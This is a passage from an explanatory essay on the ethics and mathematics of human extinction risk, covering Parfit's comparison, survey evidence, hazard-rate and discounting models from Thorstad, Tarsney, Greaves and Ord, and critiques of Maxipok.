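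The weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 3% chance of something that kills every group, such as a disease that spreads between them or a second war, the chance of extinction is at least 3% however many groups there are. Over a million-year future, that adds 30,000 system-years to the expected harm. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlated failures would make her figures too low, but she thinks large ones are unlikely because no disaster affects the whole world equally. A nuclear winter, for example, might end farming across the Northern Hemisphere but not everywhere in the Southern.

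Her work is the most detailed attempt described here to put bounds on direct extinction, but, as she says, it is a first attempt, and parts of it took only 5 to 10 hours of research. It also leaves out cases where survivors live on but never rebuild, which count towards q too.

Humanity might also rebuild and still be worse off. One possible reason is that industrial societies burn the coal and oil that are easiest to reach and scatter phosphorus and metals that are hard to collect again. A later society would have to use what is left, so it would probably develop more slowly. That could be dangerous if there is a stage at which people can destroy their civilisation but cannot yet protect it, since a slower society would spend longer in that stage.

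A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a civilisation needs 200 years to get through the dangerous stage, and each year carries a 0.2% chance of collapse. Its chance of getting through is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%. If every collapse doubles the time that the next civilisation needs, the second has a 45% chance, the third 20% and the fourth 4%. If humanity always rebuilds, the chance that some civilisation eventually gets through is 86% before any collapse and 58% after the first one. If nearly all the value of the future lies beyond the dangerous stage, one collapse therefore loses about a third as much value as extinction would.

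Now suppose each collapse makes the next attempt take four times as long. The chance of eventual success is then 74% before a collapse and 20% after it. A war that kills 99% of people and causes a collapse therefore does more harm than the further step to extinction. This reverses Parfit's ranking even though no recovery fails.

Nobody has measured how much a collapse would slow the next civilisation, so these multipliers are guesses, and they may be too high. Survivors would inherit refined metal that earlier people had to dig out and smelt, along with books that explain how to use it. Much of this advantage would fade within a few centuries as the metal rusted and the books decayed, so it would help most if rebuilding started early. A slower society might also face a lower yearly risk. The evidence on survival supports Parfit fairly well, since a war that killed 99% of people would leave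 80 million, about a thousand times the upper end of Rodriguez's 50% range. We have much weaker evidence about whether their descendants would have prospects as good as ours.

### Do people judge extinction uniquely bad?

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him and find the first step larger. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general, and 78% said it would be bad. The better these participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

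The main experiments used a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Usually, more than four-fifths ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

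The researchers ran the experiment with 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at the University of Oxford. They divided participants at random between a plain version of the question and several altered ones:

- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** people lose the ability to have children, and nobody dies.
- **Reminder:** the text asks participants to consider long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.
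- **Utopia:** humanity, if it survives, lives for a very long time in a far better world.

They also gave the plain and utopian versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the percentage of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
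|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the public and for students. The altered versions made a clear difference, except for sterilisation in the American sample, where the rise from 19% to 29% was not quite statistically significant.

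Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences. They used the sterilisation and zebra versions to weaken the focus on deaths, and the reminder to draw attention to the long-term consequences. The reminder is the most persuasive evidence because it roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit without changing any facts about the catastrophes. The zebra result could also be due to people being used to thinking about wild animals as species and about humans as individuals.

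They also take the gap between the reminder and the utopia as evidence that the quality of the future matters to people. It probably does, but recovery and a very long future are also described as certain in the utopia and only as possible in the reminder. Some participants may have changed their answers because q had fallen to zero rather than because the future was happier. A version with certain recovery and an ordinary future would separate these two explanations.

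Another limitation is that participants chose the larger step without saying how much larger it was, so someone who thought the second step was twice the first gave the same answer as someone who thought it was infinitely larger. The answers can't distinguish the divergence claim from a modest preference for survival, and they don't settle which view is correct. People who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were more likely to agree with Parfit, which Schubert and colleagues treat as a hint that reflection favours his view. But the effect was small, and a person can reflect carefully and still care most about people alive now.

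The British result held up in the American and student samples, but the same team ran all three experiments. No independent group appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. The closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the earlier study. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of participants called extinction within a century bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad.

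Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. We would expect a far lower figure from someone who thought extinction was infinitely bad, or even thousands of times worse than any disaster that allows recovery. Yet 63% of the same American sample agreed that reducing the risk should already be the highest priority, although their median estimate of the risk was only 5%. A survey with answers this inconsistent can show that most people dislike the idea of extinction, but it cannot reliably measure how much worse they think extinction is than a disaster humanity survives.

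## Is a lost future infinite, or only very large?

A future that carries the same risk of ruin every year has a finite expected value, even if it has no fixed end. Taleb and colleagues assume such a repeated risk when they argue that anyone who keeps risking ruin will eventually suffer it. That argument conflicts with their claim that ruin does infinite harm, because a system that is bound to end anyway has only a limited future to lose. The expected value is infinite only if the risk falls towards zero fast enough, or if the system's value flow grows fast enough to offset the risk.

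### Certain ruin and expected life

If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ruin is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, this gives the same 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures as before, and the chance passes 50% after about 6,930. According to the ruin theorem, the chance of ruin approaches 100% as n grows for any fixed p above zero, because (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks towards zero.

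The same reasoning gives the system's expected remaining life. Suppose there is one exposure a year, so that p is the hazard rate r. The system exists this year, has a chance of 1 − r of existing next year, and a chance of (1 − r)² of existing the year after. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of years:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the system's expected life is 10,000 years, so destroying it now causes an expected harm of 10,000 system-years. The harm is finite even though the destruction is permanent, because duration-weighted harm is measured against an undamaged system, which would not have lasted forever either.

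A single gamble then has a modest expected loss, which is one system-year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 system-years. Under cost-benefit analysis, the gamble is worth taking if its benefit exceeds that loss, but Taleb and colleagues hold that such analysis is useless where ruin is possible.

They could reply that precaution is meant to stop people from taking such risks at all, and their case is much stronger against a policy of taking them than against one gamble. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate that the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. If humanity faced only that risk, its expected future would be a million years. A policy that added a 1-in-10,000 risk every year would cut this to about 9,900 years, destroying 99% of the future's expected value. That is a powerful reason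 for precaution, but the loss is finite, at about 990,000 system-years.

### When the expected future is infinite

The ruin theorem assumes that the risk stays the same. If it changes, the chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each period:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

As long as no single period makes ruin certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. A risk that starts at 1% this century and halves every century adds up to 2%, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If value keeps accruing at a steady rate, the expected value of that future is infinite.

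If the risk declines more slowly, ruin can be certain even though the expected life is infinite. If the risk is 1/100 this century, 1/101 in the next, 1/102 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is 99/(99 + n). That chance falls to zero, so ruin is certain, but it falls so slowly that the expected life is infinite. Certain ruin therefore doesn't guarantee a finite expected future, though a risk that stays above some fixed level does.

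Growth is another exception. If the risk is 20% per century and each century is at least 25% more valuable than the last, the expected value is infinite even though the expected life is short. Growth of 25% per century is only about 0.2% a year. *High risk, low reward* calls endless exponential growth implausible. It gives the example of income, which averages about $12,000 per person today and would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries if it grew by 2.1% a year. If value instead grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square or cube of that number, the expected value is finite at any constant risk.

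### Parfit's comparison with a risk in every century

Parfit's second step, from 99% dead to everyone dead, was more than 4,000 times as large as the first when we assumed a million-year future and certain regrowth at 2% a year. A constant yearly risk of extinction changes this ratio, because humanity might have died out before reaching the years lost to the war. We therefore multiply each year's shortfall by the chance that humanity would still have existed that year without the war.

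The table does this for four levels of risk. It assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover fully unless ruin occurs, and that they face the same yearly risk as an undamaged world.

| Risk of ruin | Loss if 99% die, in system-years | Loss if everyone dies, in system-years | Step from 99% to everyone, compared with the step from peace to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% per century | 109 | 145 | one third |
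| 1 in 6 per century | 183 | 549 | 2 times |
| 1% per century | 227 | 9,950 | 43 times |
| One in a million per year | 230 | 1,000,000 | about 4,300 times |

The 1 in 6 figure is Ord's 2020 estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Applying it to every later century is only an illustration, since Ord expects the risk to fall if humanity gets through the present danger. If the risk did stay at 1 in 6 per century, Parfit's ranking would still hold, but the second step would be only twice as large as the first. Above about 27% per century, the first step would be larger.

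The loss from extinction changes a hundredfold between the last two rows, while the loss from the 99% war hardly changes because most of the recovery happens within a few centuries. So the claim that extinction is thousands of times worse than a disaster with recovery depends on the future having very little risk, and Parfit's ranking is most secure for people who think humanity is fairly safe.

### What is one safer century worth?

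A large future does not by itself make every reduction in risk very valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this in *High risk, low reward*, with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a share s without affecting later centuries. The chance of getting through the century rises by s × r. Getting through it secures the value of this century plus the expected value of the later ones, which together equal 1/r centuries. The gain is

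s × r × (1/r) = s centuries

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, with 5 centuries at stake, so it is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by 1 percentage point, with 50 centuries at stake, so it is also worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, or 100 system-years.

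For equal reductions in percentage points, preventing extinction becomes less valuable as the risk rises, contrary to the common view that a high risk makes prevention more valuable. A higher risk can be reduced by more, but it also shortens the future that prevention would save. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 50 years when it starts at 2%, and 5 years when it starts at 20%.

More optimistic versions of the model raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half the present century's value. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth four and a half times the present century's value. At a risk of 0.02%, the same proportional cut is worth 500 times the present century's value under linear growth and about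 5 million times under quadratic growth. If value does not grow, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies similar reasoning to an influential estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological attacks and accidents by 1%, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. At their highest estimate of the risk, 2% per century, the programme would save a year of life for 12.5 cents. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the price rises to $50, because most of those future people would never have lived anyway. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the price rises to $250. Thorstad estimates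 that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

The cancelling depends on the assumption that people who avoid extinction now will face the same danger in every later century. Most people who think the present risk is high reject that assumption.

### A time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a technological civilisation passes through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its power. If it survives, it becomes safe. Thorstad models this as N centuries at a high risk r, followed by a low risk that lasts. If S is the expected value of the safe future, cutting this century's risk by a share s is worth

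s × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] centuries + s × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term, the gain during the perilous period, is always less than one century. The second term, the extra chance of reaching the safe future multiplied by that future's value, can be enormous. The table shows the value, in system-years, of cutting a risk of 20% per century by a tenth.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
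|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 5 centuries | 88 | 830 | 8,200 |
| 10 centuries | 36 | 280 | 2,700 |
| 20 centuries | 13 | 39 | 300 |
| 50 centuries | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a safe period, the same cut is worth 10 system-years. The value is therefore very large only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Someone who faces a 20% daily risk of death for one weekend has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. If the same risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might prefer to enjoy the time left.

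The hypothesis also makes the future worth much more. In Thorstad's model, which counts a century only if humanity survives to its end, the future is worth 400 system-years if the risk stays at 20% per century. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries at 20%, the future is worth about 640,000 system-years.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful. He therefore thinks they need a specific reason to expect the risk to fall, and he examines three possible reasons.

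One reason given for the hypothesis that extinction risk will fall sharply is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how this would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. If countries acted together, for example, each would count everyone's losses and not just its own. But a country with 5% of the world's people would then have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, which he thinks is far too small an increase to support the hypothesis.

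Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Under certain conditions, existential risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero, fast enough that the sum of all future risks is finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

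Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear new technologies such as engineered diseases. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety. In practice, each country gains by leaving the cost to others, and people not yet born cannot vote.

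The remaining reason is that humanity will spread to other planets, so no single disaster can reach everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord's figure for all natural risks is tiny compared with his 1 in 6 for total risk. It would help less against an engineered disease that travellers could carry or a hostile artificial intelligence. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years. Thorstad leaves out the possibility that artificial intelligence could bring lasting safety, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.

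His objections show that nobody has established the hypothesis, but even a small chance that it is true matters a great deal. Someone might give a 1% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 99% chance to constant danger. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 170 system-years, 17 times its value under constant danger alone. A sceptic who thinks the value is low has to believe that lasting safety is very unlikely, not merely unproven.

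### How long do the effects of an action last?

The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing extinction soon mostly makes slightly longer futures more likely, not vastly longer ones. In its extreme example, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. It assumes that the effect of prevention shrinks exponentially as futures become more valuable, so the gain in the best futures is practically zero.

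That assumption needs an argument, because people who escape one disaster do not usually die in another a year later. If the risk of extinction is a constant 1 in 6 per century, preventing extinction today gives humanity a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. The post is more convincing when the cause of the danger remains, for example when a government avoids one nuclear war but keeps the weapons and the quarrel that nearly caused it.

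In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney estimates how much the duration of such effects matters. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.) He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

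Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked only on reducing the risk for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this figure far too pessimistic but uses it to make the comparison hard for longtermism.

The benefit continues until some later event makes the original difference irrelevant. Humanity might die out for another reason, or, if it had already died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. In the second case the loss from extinction is not permanent, because someone else eventually makes it up. If r is the combined yearly rate of both kinds of event, the chance that the difference lasts for t years is about e⁻ʳᵗ. For a humanity that stays on Earth at its present level of well-being,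 the expected benefit is

p × v × ∫ e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where p is the change in the chance of survival, v is the value produced each year, and the integral runs from a thousand years from now until the Earth becomes uninhabitable about 500 million years later.

Tarsney's other model allows for space travel. From about the year 3000, humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The population eventually grows with the cube of time. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of public health.

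| Rate of cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity stays on Earth, preventing extinction is better only if the rate is below about 0.000000012 per year, or 1 in 83 million. If humanity settles the stars, the threshold rises to 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in the rate makes the result 10,000 times better.

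The very strict threshold on Earth depends heavily on the pessimistic starting figures. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion and the future Earth held 100 times as much well-being as today's, any rate below about 0.6% per year would be low enough. The model therefore does not prove that the future is too uncertain to matter, even if humanity never leaves Earth.

Tarsney also allows for doubt about the rate and about which model is right. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the rate is at most one in a million per year. These possibilities alone make prevention at least 47 times as valuable as public health. The conclusion then depends on a very small chance of an enormous benefit, and Tarsney is uneasy about acting on such chances. He leans towards caring more about the next thousands or millions of years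 than about billions or trillions.

### Discounting for time and for risk

In all these models, risk has the same effect as a discount rate. Some economists also apply a pure time preference, which counts later well-being for less simply because it comes later. If the pure rate is δ and the hazard rate is r, an endless future with a steady value flow is worth about

1/(δ + r) system-years

With a pure discount rate of 1% a year and no risk, an endless future is worth 100 system-years. Adding a risk of 1 in 6 per century lowers this to about 85.

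The two kinds of discounting enter the formula in the same way but have different justifications. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Many philosophers see no good reason for this, since suffering is no milder because it happens later. Discounting for risk treats people in all periods equally, and lowers the expected value of later lives only because those people may never live. *High risk, low reward* suggests that critics of longtermism could avoid this moral difficulty by relying on high risk instead of pure time preference.

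That substitute works only while the risk stays high. Making the world safer lowers the risk discount and so makes the future more valuable, but it does not change a pure rate. People who discount only for risk must therefore count a very long future in full if they come to believe that humanity will be safe.

Uncertainty about the risk also weakens the discount. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Using the average risk of 0.505% gives an expected life of only 198 years. But a 1% risk gives 100 years and a 0.01% risk gives 10,000, so the correct average is 5,050. If humanity survives for a thousand years, that is strong evidence that the risk was the lower one. As Tarsney points out, the discount rate for distant times therefore approaches the lowest rate considered possible.

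### Physical limits and endless futures

Physics may make the future finite even if humanity avoids every other danger. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about 500 million years at the earliest. For a humanity that leaves the solar system, Tarsney uses a limit of 100 trillion years, when the last stars should burn out. *High risk, low reward* adds that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space.

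If time and the value flow are both limited, the loss of the whole future is finite, and a low enough probability can make the expected loss small. At today's value flow, 100 trillion years are worth 10¹⁴ system-years. A 1-in-10²⁰ chance of losing them is an expected loss of a millionth of a system-year, or about half a minute of everything humanity produces. Settling other stars would make the possible loss far larger but still finite.

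Humanity may last for far less time than the limits allow. Thorstad criticises a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be below about 1.8 in a million per century. That is around 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century, so the risk in each century may have to fall enormously to achieve a reduction that looks tiny over the whole future.

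Nobody can be certain that the physical limits are right. Tarsney mentions theories in which the universe passes through endless cycles, and a civilisation might survive by passing information from one cycle to the next. Even then, a constant hazard rate r gives a finite expected life of 1/r, so the lost future would be infinite only if the risk fell fast enough, or value grew fast enough to outpace it. But anyone who gives this combination a probability above zero, and multiplies that probability by an infinite value, gets an infinite expected loss from extinction.

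An infinite expected value can also come from uncertainty about the risk alone. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1%, and time has no limit. Every risk above zero gives a finite expected life, but those very close to zero give such long lives that the average is infinite. If the future must end after 100 trillion years, roughly when the last stars burn out, the same assumptions give an expected life of only about 2,800 years, so the rest of the infinite total comes from later times.

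The infinity claim therefore has a much narrower basis than Taleb and colleagues suggest. Extinction is permanent, but it is an infinite harm only if the future it ends had some chance of continuing without limit. That chance may be extremely small, but current physics cannot show that it is zero. *High risk, low reward* recommends caution about drawing practical conclusions from this possibility, since philosophers have not agreed on how to compare choices that involve infinite values.

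## What is lost when a future ceases to exist, and is it always a loss?

The harm done by extinction depends on what counts as value. If the well-being of people not yet born counts in full, extinction can be thousands of times worse than a war that kills 99% of people. If only people already alive count, killing the last 1% adds about 1% to the harm. If the future would have held more misery than happiness, extinction is a benefit.

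### Four accounts of the value flow

Most of the figures so far count the well-being of everyone who would have lived. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied a simple version of this account to a new particle collider in New York State, which some people had feared could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years of operation, and called this safe. Kent multiplied their limit by the 6 billion people then alive to get 120 expected deaths, and argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

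He then added the people who would never be born. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time, for a billion years, and each lives for 100 years, the total is

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

At the same upper bound on the risk, the expected loss is 2 billion lives, though Kent noted that the true risk was zero according to current theory. Starting from British rules on radioactive waste, he argued that an acceptable yearly risk of killing everyone would be far below 1 in 10¹⁵, or far below 1 in 10²² if future lives count.

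Kent called the estimate crude and himself raised the objection that, if the loss of future lives is a separate harm, it is unclear who suffers it. He thought both the people who would never exist and the people deprived of descendants suffer it, but conceded that each answer has difficulties.

Person-affecting views avoid the question by leaving those future people out. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (Thornley 2024) defines them as views that permit us to create people who would enjoy good lives but don't require it. On these views, extinction is bad for the people it kills and for those who wanted children or grandchildren, but its harm does not include the lost happiness of people who are never born. With 8 billion people alive, going from peace to 99% dead kills 7.92 billion, and going from there to extinction kills another 80 million. The first loss is 99 times as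 large as the second, which reverses Parfit's ranking.

Person-affecting views have trouble with policies that change who is born. Suppose a country exhausts its soil, and life there two centuries later is worse than it would have been. A careful policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so different people would have been born. The careless policy therefore seems to have harmed nobody, since those who suffer from it would not otherwise exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Some person-affecting views accept this result, while others say that anyone who is going to create a person should create the one who will be better off. Thornley argues that both kinds must accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions, and suggests that governments should do more to prevent extinction this century.

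On a different account, the loss is of unfinished projects and traditions. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. On this view, the second step, from 80 million survivors to none, can easily be the larger loss, because the survivors could have kept many languages, religions and sciences alive. But the loss lasts only as long as the traditions would have. If a language would have died out in 500 years anyway, extinction deprives its speakers of 500 years of it, however long humanity might have survived.

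A related argument is that people owe it to earlier generations to keep humanity going, because those generations made sacrifices for the future. Kaczmarek and Beard defend a version of it in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. Finneron-Burns (2021) replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that they don't make clear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks their case needs an unsupported assumption about the benefits of existing at all.

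On the remaining account, extinction destroys humanity's potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a war that kills 99% of people destroys hardly any of it, as long as the survivors could recover, and extinction destroys all of it. This account is the closest of the four to Taleb and colleagues' divergence claim, since nearly all the harm comes at the very end of the scale. However, it leaves out how likely the best future is, which is one reason Greaves rejects it.

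### How much must be lost, and judged when?

Greaves asks whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe because of what actually follows or because of what people could expect to follow. If only actual results count, then helping a stranger across the road is an existential catastrophe if it leads, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She finds this a little strange, because nobody could have foreseen the result, but not clearly wrong. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude this case, but it would also exclude extinction, because most of the harm of extinction lies in the years that follow.

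Judging by expectations gives a definition that we can write as a formula. Let E[V] be the expected value of the world, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The event is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

The event must remove more than a share α of the expected value that extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable. Ord thinks that at most about a tenth of the future's value can remain after an existential catastrophe. A regime that permanently destroyed 60% of the future's value would therefore qualify at Greaves's lower threshold but not at Ord's.

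The word "given" in the formula needs careful interpretation. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly makes itself permanent, while its subjects go on hoping to overthrow it. When they discover that it is permanent, their expectations for the future fall sharply, so the discovery seems to be the catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe, so she prefers a version that counts only the difference an event causes, not what it merely reveals.

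Greaves also examines definitions based on potential. If potential is the value of the best possible future, it may never fall, because even after extinction there is a minuscule chance that atoms will rearrange themselves into living people. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would also leave potential intact. Another proposal defines potential as the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. This overlooks why dictatorships are catastrophes, which is that people will not act as well as possible. Greaves concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is just expected value. The sharp jump in harm between 99% and 100% of people dying then disappears, and the size of the gap again depends on the chance of recovery.

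The definition uses extinction as its benchmark, so the definition works only if extinction is bad. If the future is expected to be worse than no future, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and an event that changes nothing counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people who do not think extinction is very bad would need a different benchmark.

### Average value and duration

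Ord writes the value of the whole future as

V = average value per year × duration

so a future can be large because it lasts a long time, because each year is very good, or both. He uses this to compare four simplified ways of changing history:

- **An advancement** brings every later stage forward by a fixed time, such as a year.
- **A speed-up** makes everything happen faster by a fixed proportion.
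- **A gain** raises the value of every year by a fixed amount.
- **An enhancement** raises the value of every year by a fixed proportion.

In the table's example, one system-year is a year at today's level. The basic future lasts a million years, averages 10 system-years per year and ends at 12. In the other columns, the future is ten times as long, or its average and final levels are ten times as high. The end date stays fixed in every case.

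| Change | Basic future | Ten times as long | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year | 11 | 11 | 119 |
| Speed-up of 1% | 19,800 | 198,000 | 198,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 per year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

An advancement replaces one year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. Its effects last forever, but its value does not grow with the length of the future. The value of a gain grows only with the length of the future, while the value of a speed-up or an enhancement also grows with how valuable that future is.

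Progress can also bring the end closer, for example by hastening the invention of a dangerous technology. If the end comes earlier along with everything else, the advancement in the basic future reduces the total by one system-year and the speed-up reduces it by about 99,000, because humanity passes through the same stages but spends less time in them.

Preventing extinction works like an enhancement. Raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 80.8% increases expected value by 1%, as does making every later year 1% better. Ord thinks it is hard for an advancement to compete with this. In a future of a million years, moving everything forward by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he considers the improvement in survival much easier to achieve.

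### Losses that last but are not total

Ord calls a lasting proportional cut in value a diminution, the opposite of an enhancement. If every future year is 10% worse, the future loses a tenth of its value. A 10% chance of extinction has the same expected loss, which is 100,000 system-years if the future would last a million years with constant value per year. The two are also equally bad under Taleb and colleagues' infinity claim, but the extinction risk is far worse under their divergence claim.

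This equality is a problem for Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (21 January 2026) argues that the rule can recommend harmful choices. In its main example, terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, making the world 5% less valuable at every later time.

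Maxipok favours the government. But without it the expected value of the future is 99% of V, and with it only 95%. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects with the formula

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

where P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The letter x marks the action and b marks doing nothing. The first part is the benefit of extra safety, which is 0.01 × V here. The second is the change in how good a surviving future is, which is −0.05 × V. Maxipok counts only the first part.

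Ignoring the second part would do little harm if every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers several arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, and people with vast wealth might spend it on endless temples to their god.

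Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most decent futures would nearly reach. Suppose value follows a curve that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and humanity's total well-being stands at 3 on the curve's scale. A lasting 10% cut lowers the total to 2.7 and the value from 0.995 to 0.991, a loss of about 0.4%. A 10% chance of extinction still costs 10%, about 25 times as much. The equality between partial loss and risk therefore holds only if value rises in proportion to well-being. (A limit of this kind breaks Ord's condition that each piece of value must belong to a particular time.)

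*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects these defences and adds two broader objections. The first is that different groups may divide the future's resources, and some will use their share well and others badly. The second is that nobody is certain enough about morality or the future to rely on Dichotomy.

The weak point of the world-government example is its assumption that the 5% loss is permanent. A 1% risk of losing a million-year future is an expected loss of 10,000 system-years. A government that destroys 5% of each year's value would have to last 200,000 years to do as much harm. If it had a 0.1% chance of falling each year, with full recovery afterwards, it would last 1,000 years on average, and the expected loss would be only 50 system-years. Following maxipok would then lead to the right choice.

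*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some arrangements made this century could become permanent, including decisions about who controls artificial general intelligence and who owns resources in space. Ord also takes this possibility seriously, but he points out that reducing existential risk has an advantage because later generations cannot undo extinction, while they might undo a bad law or improve a bad institution without help from people today.

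### Futures worse than extinction

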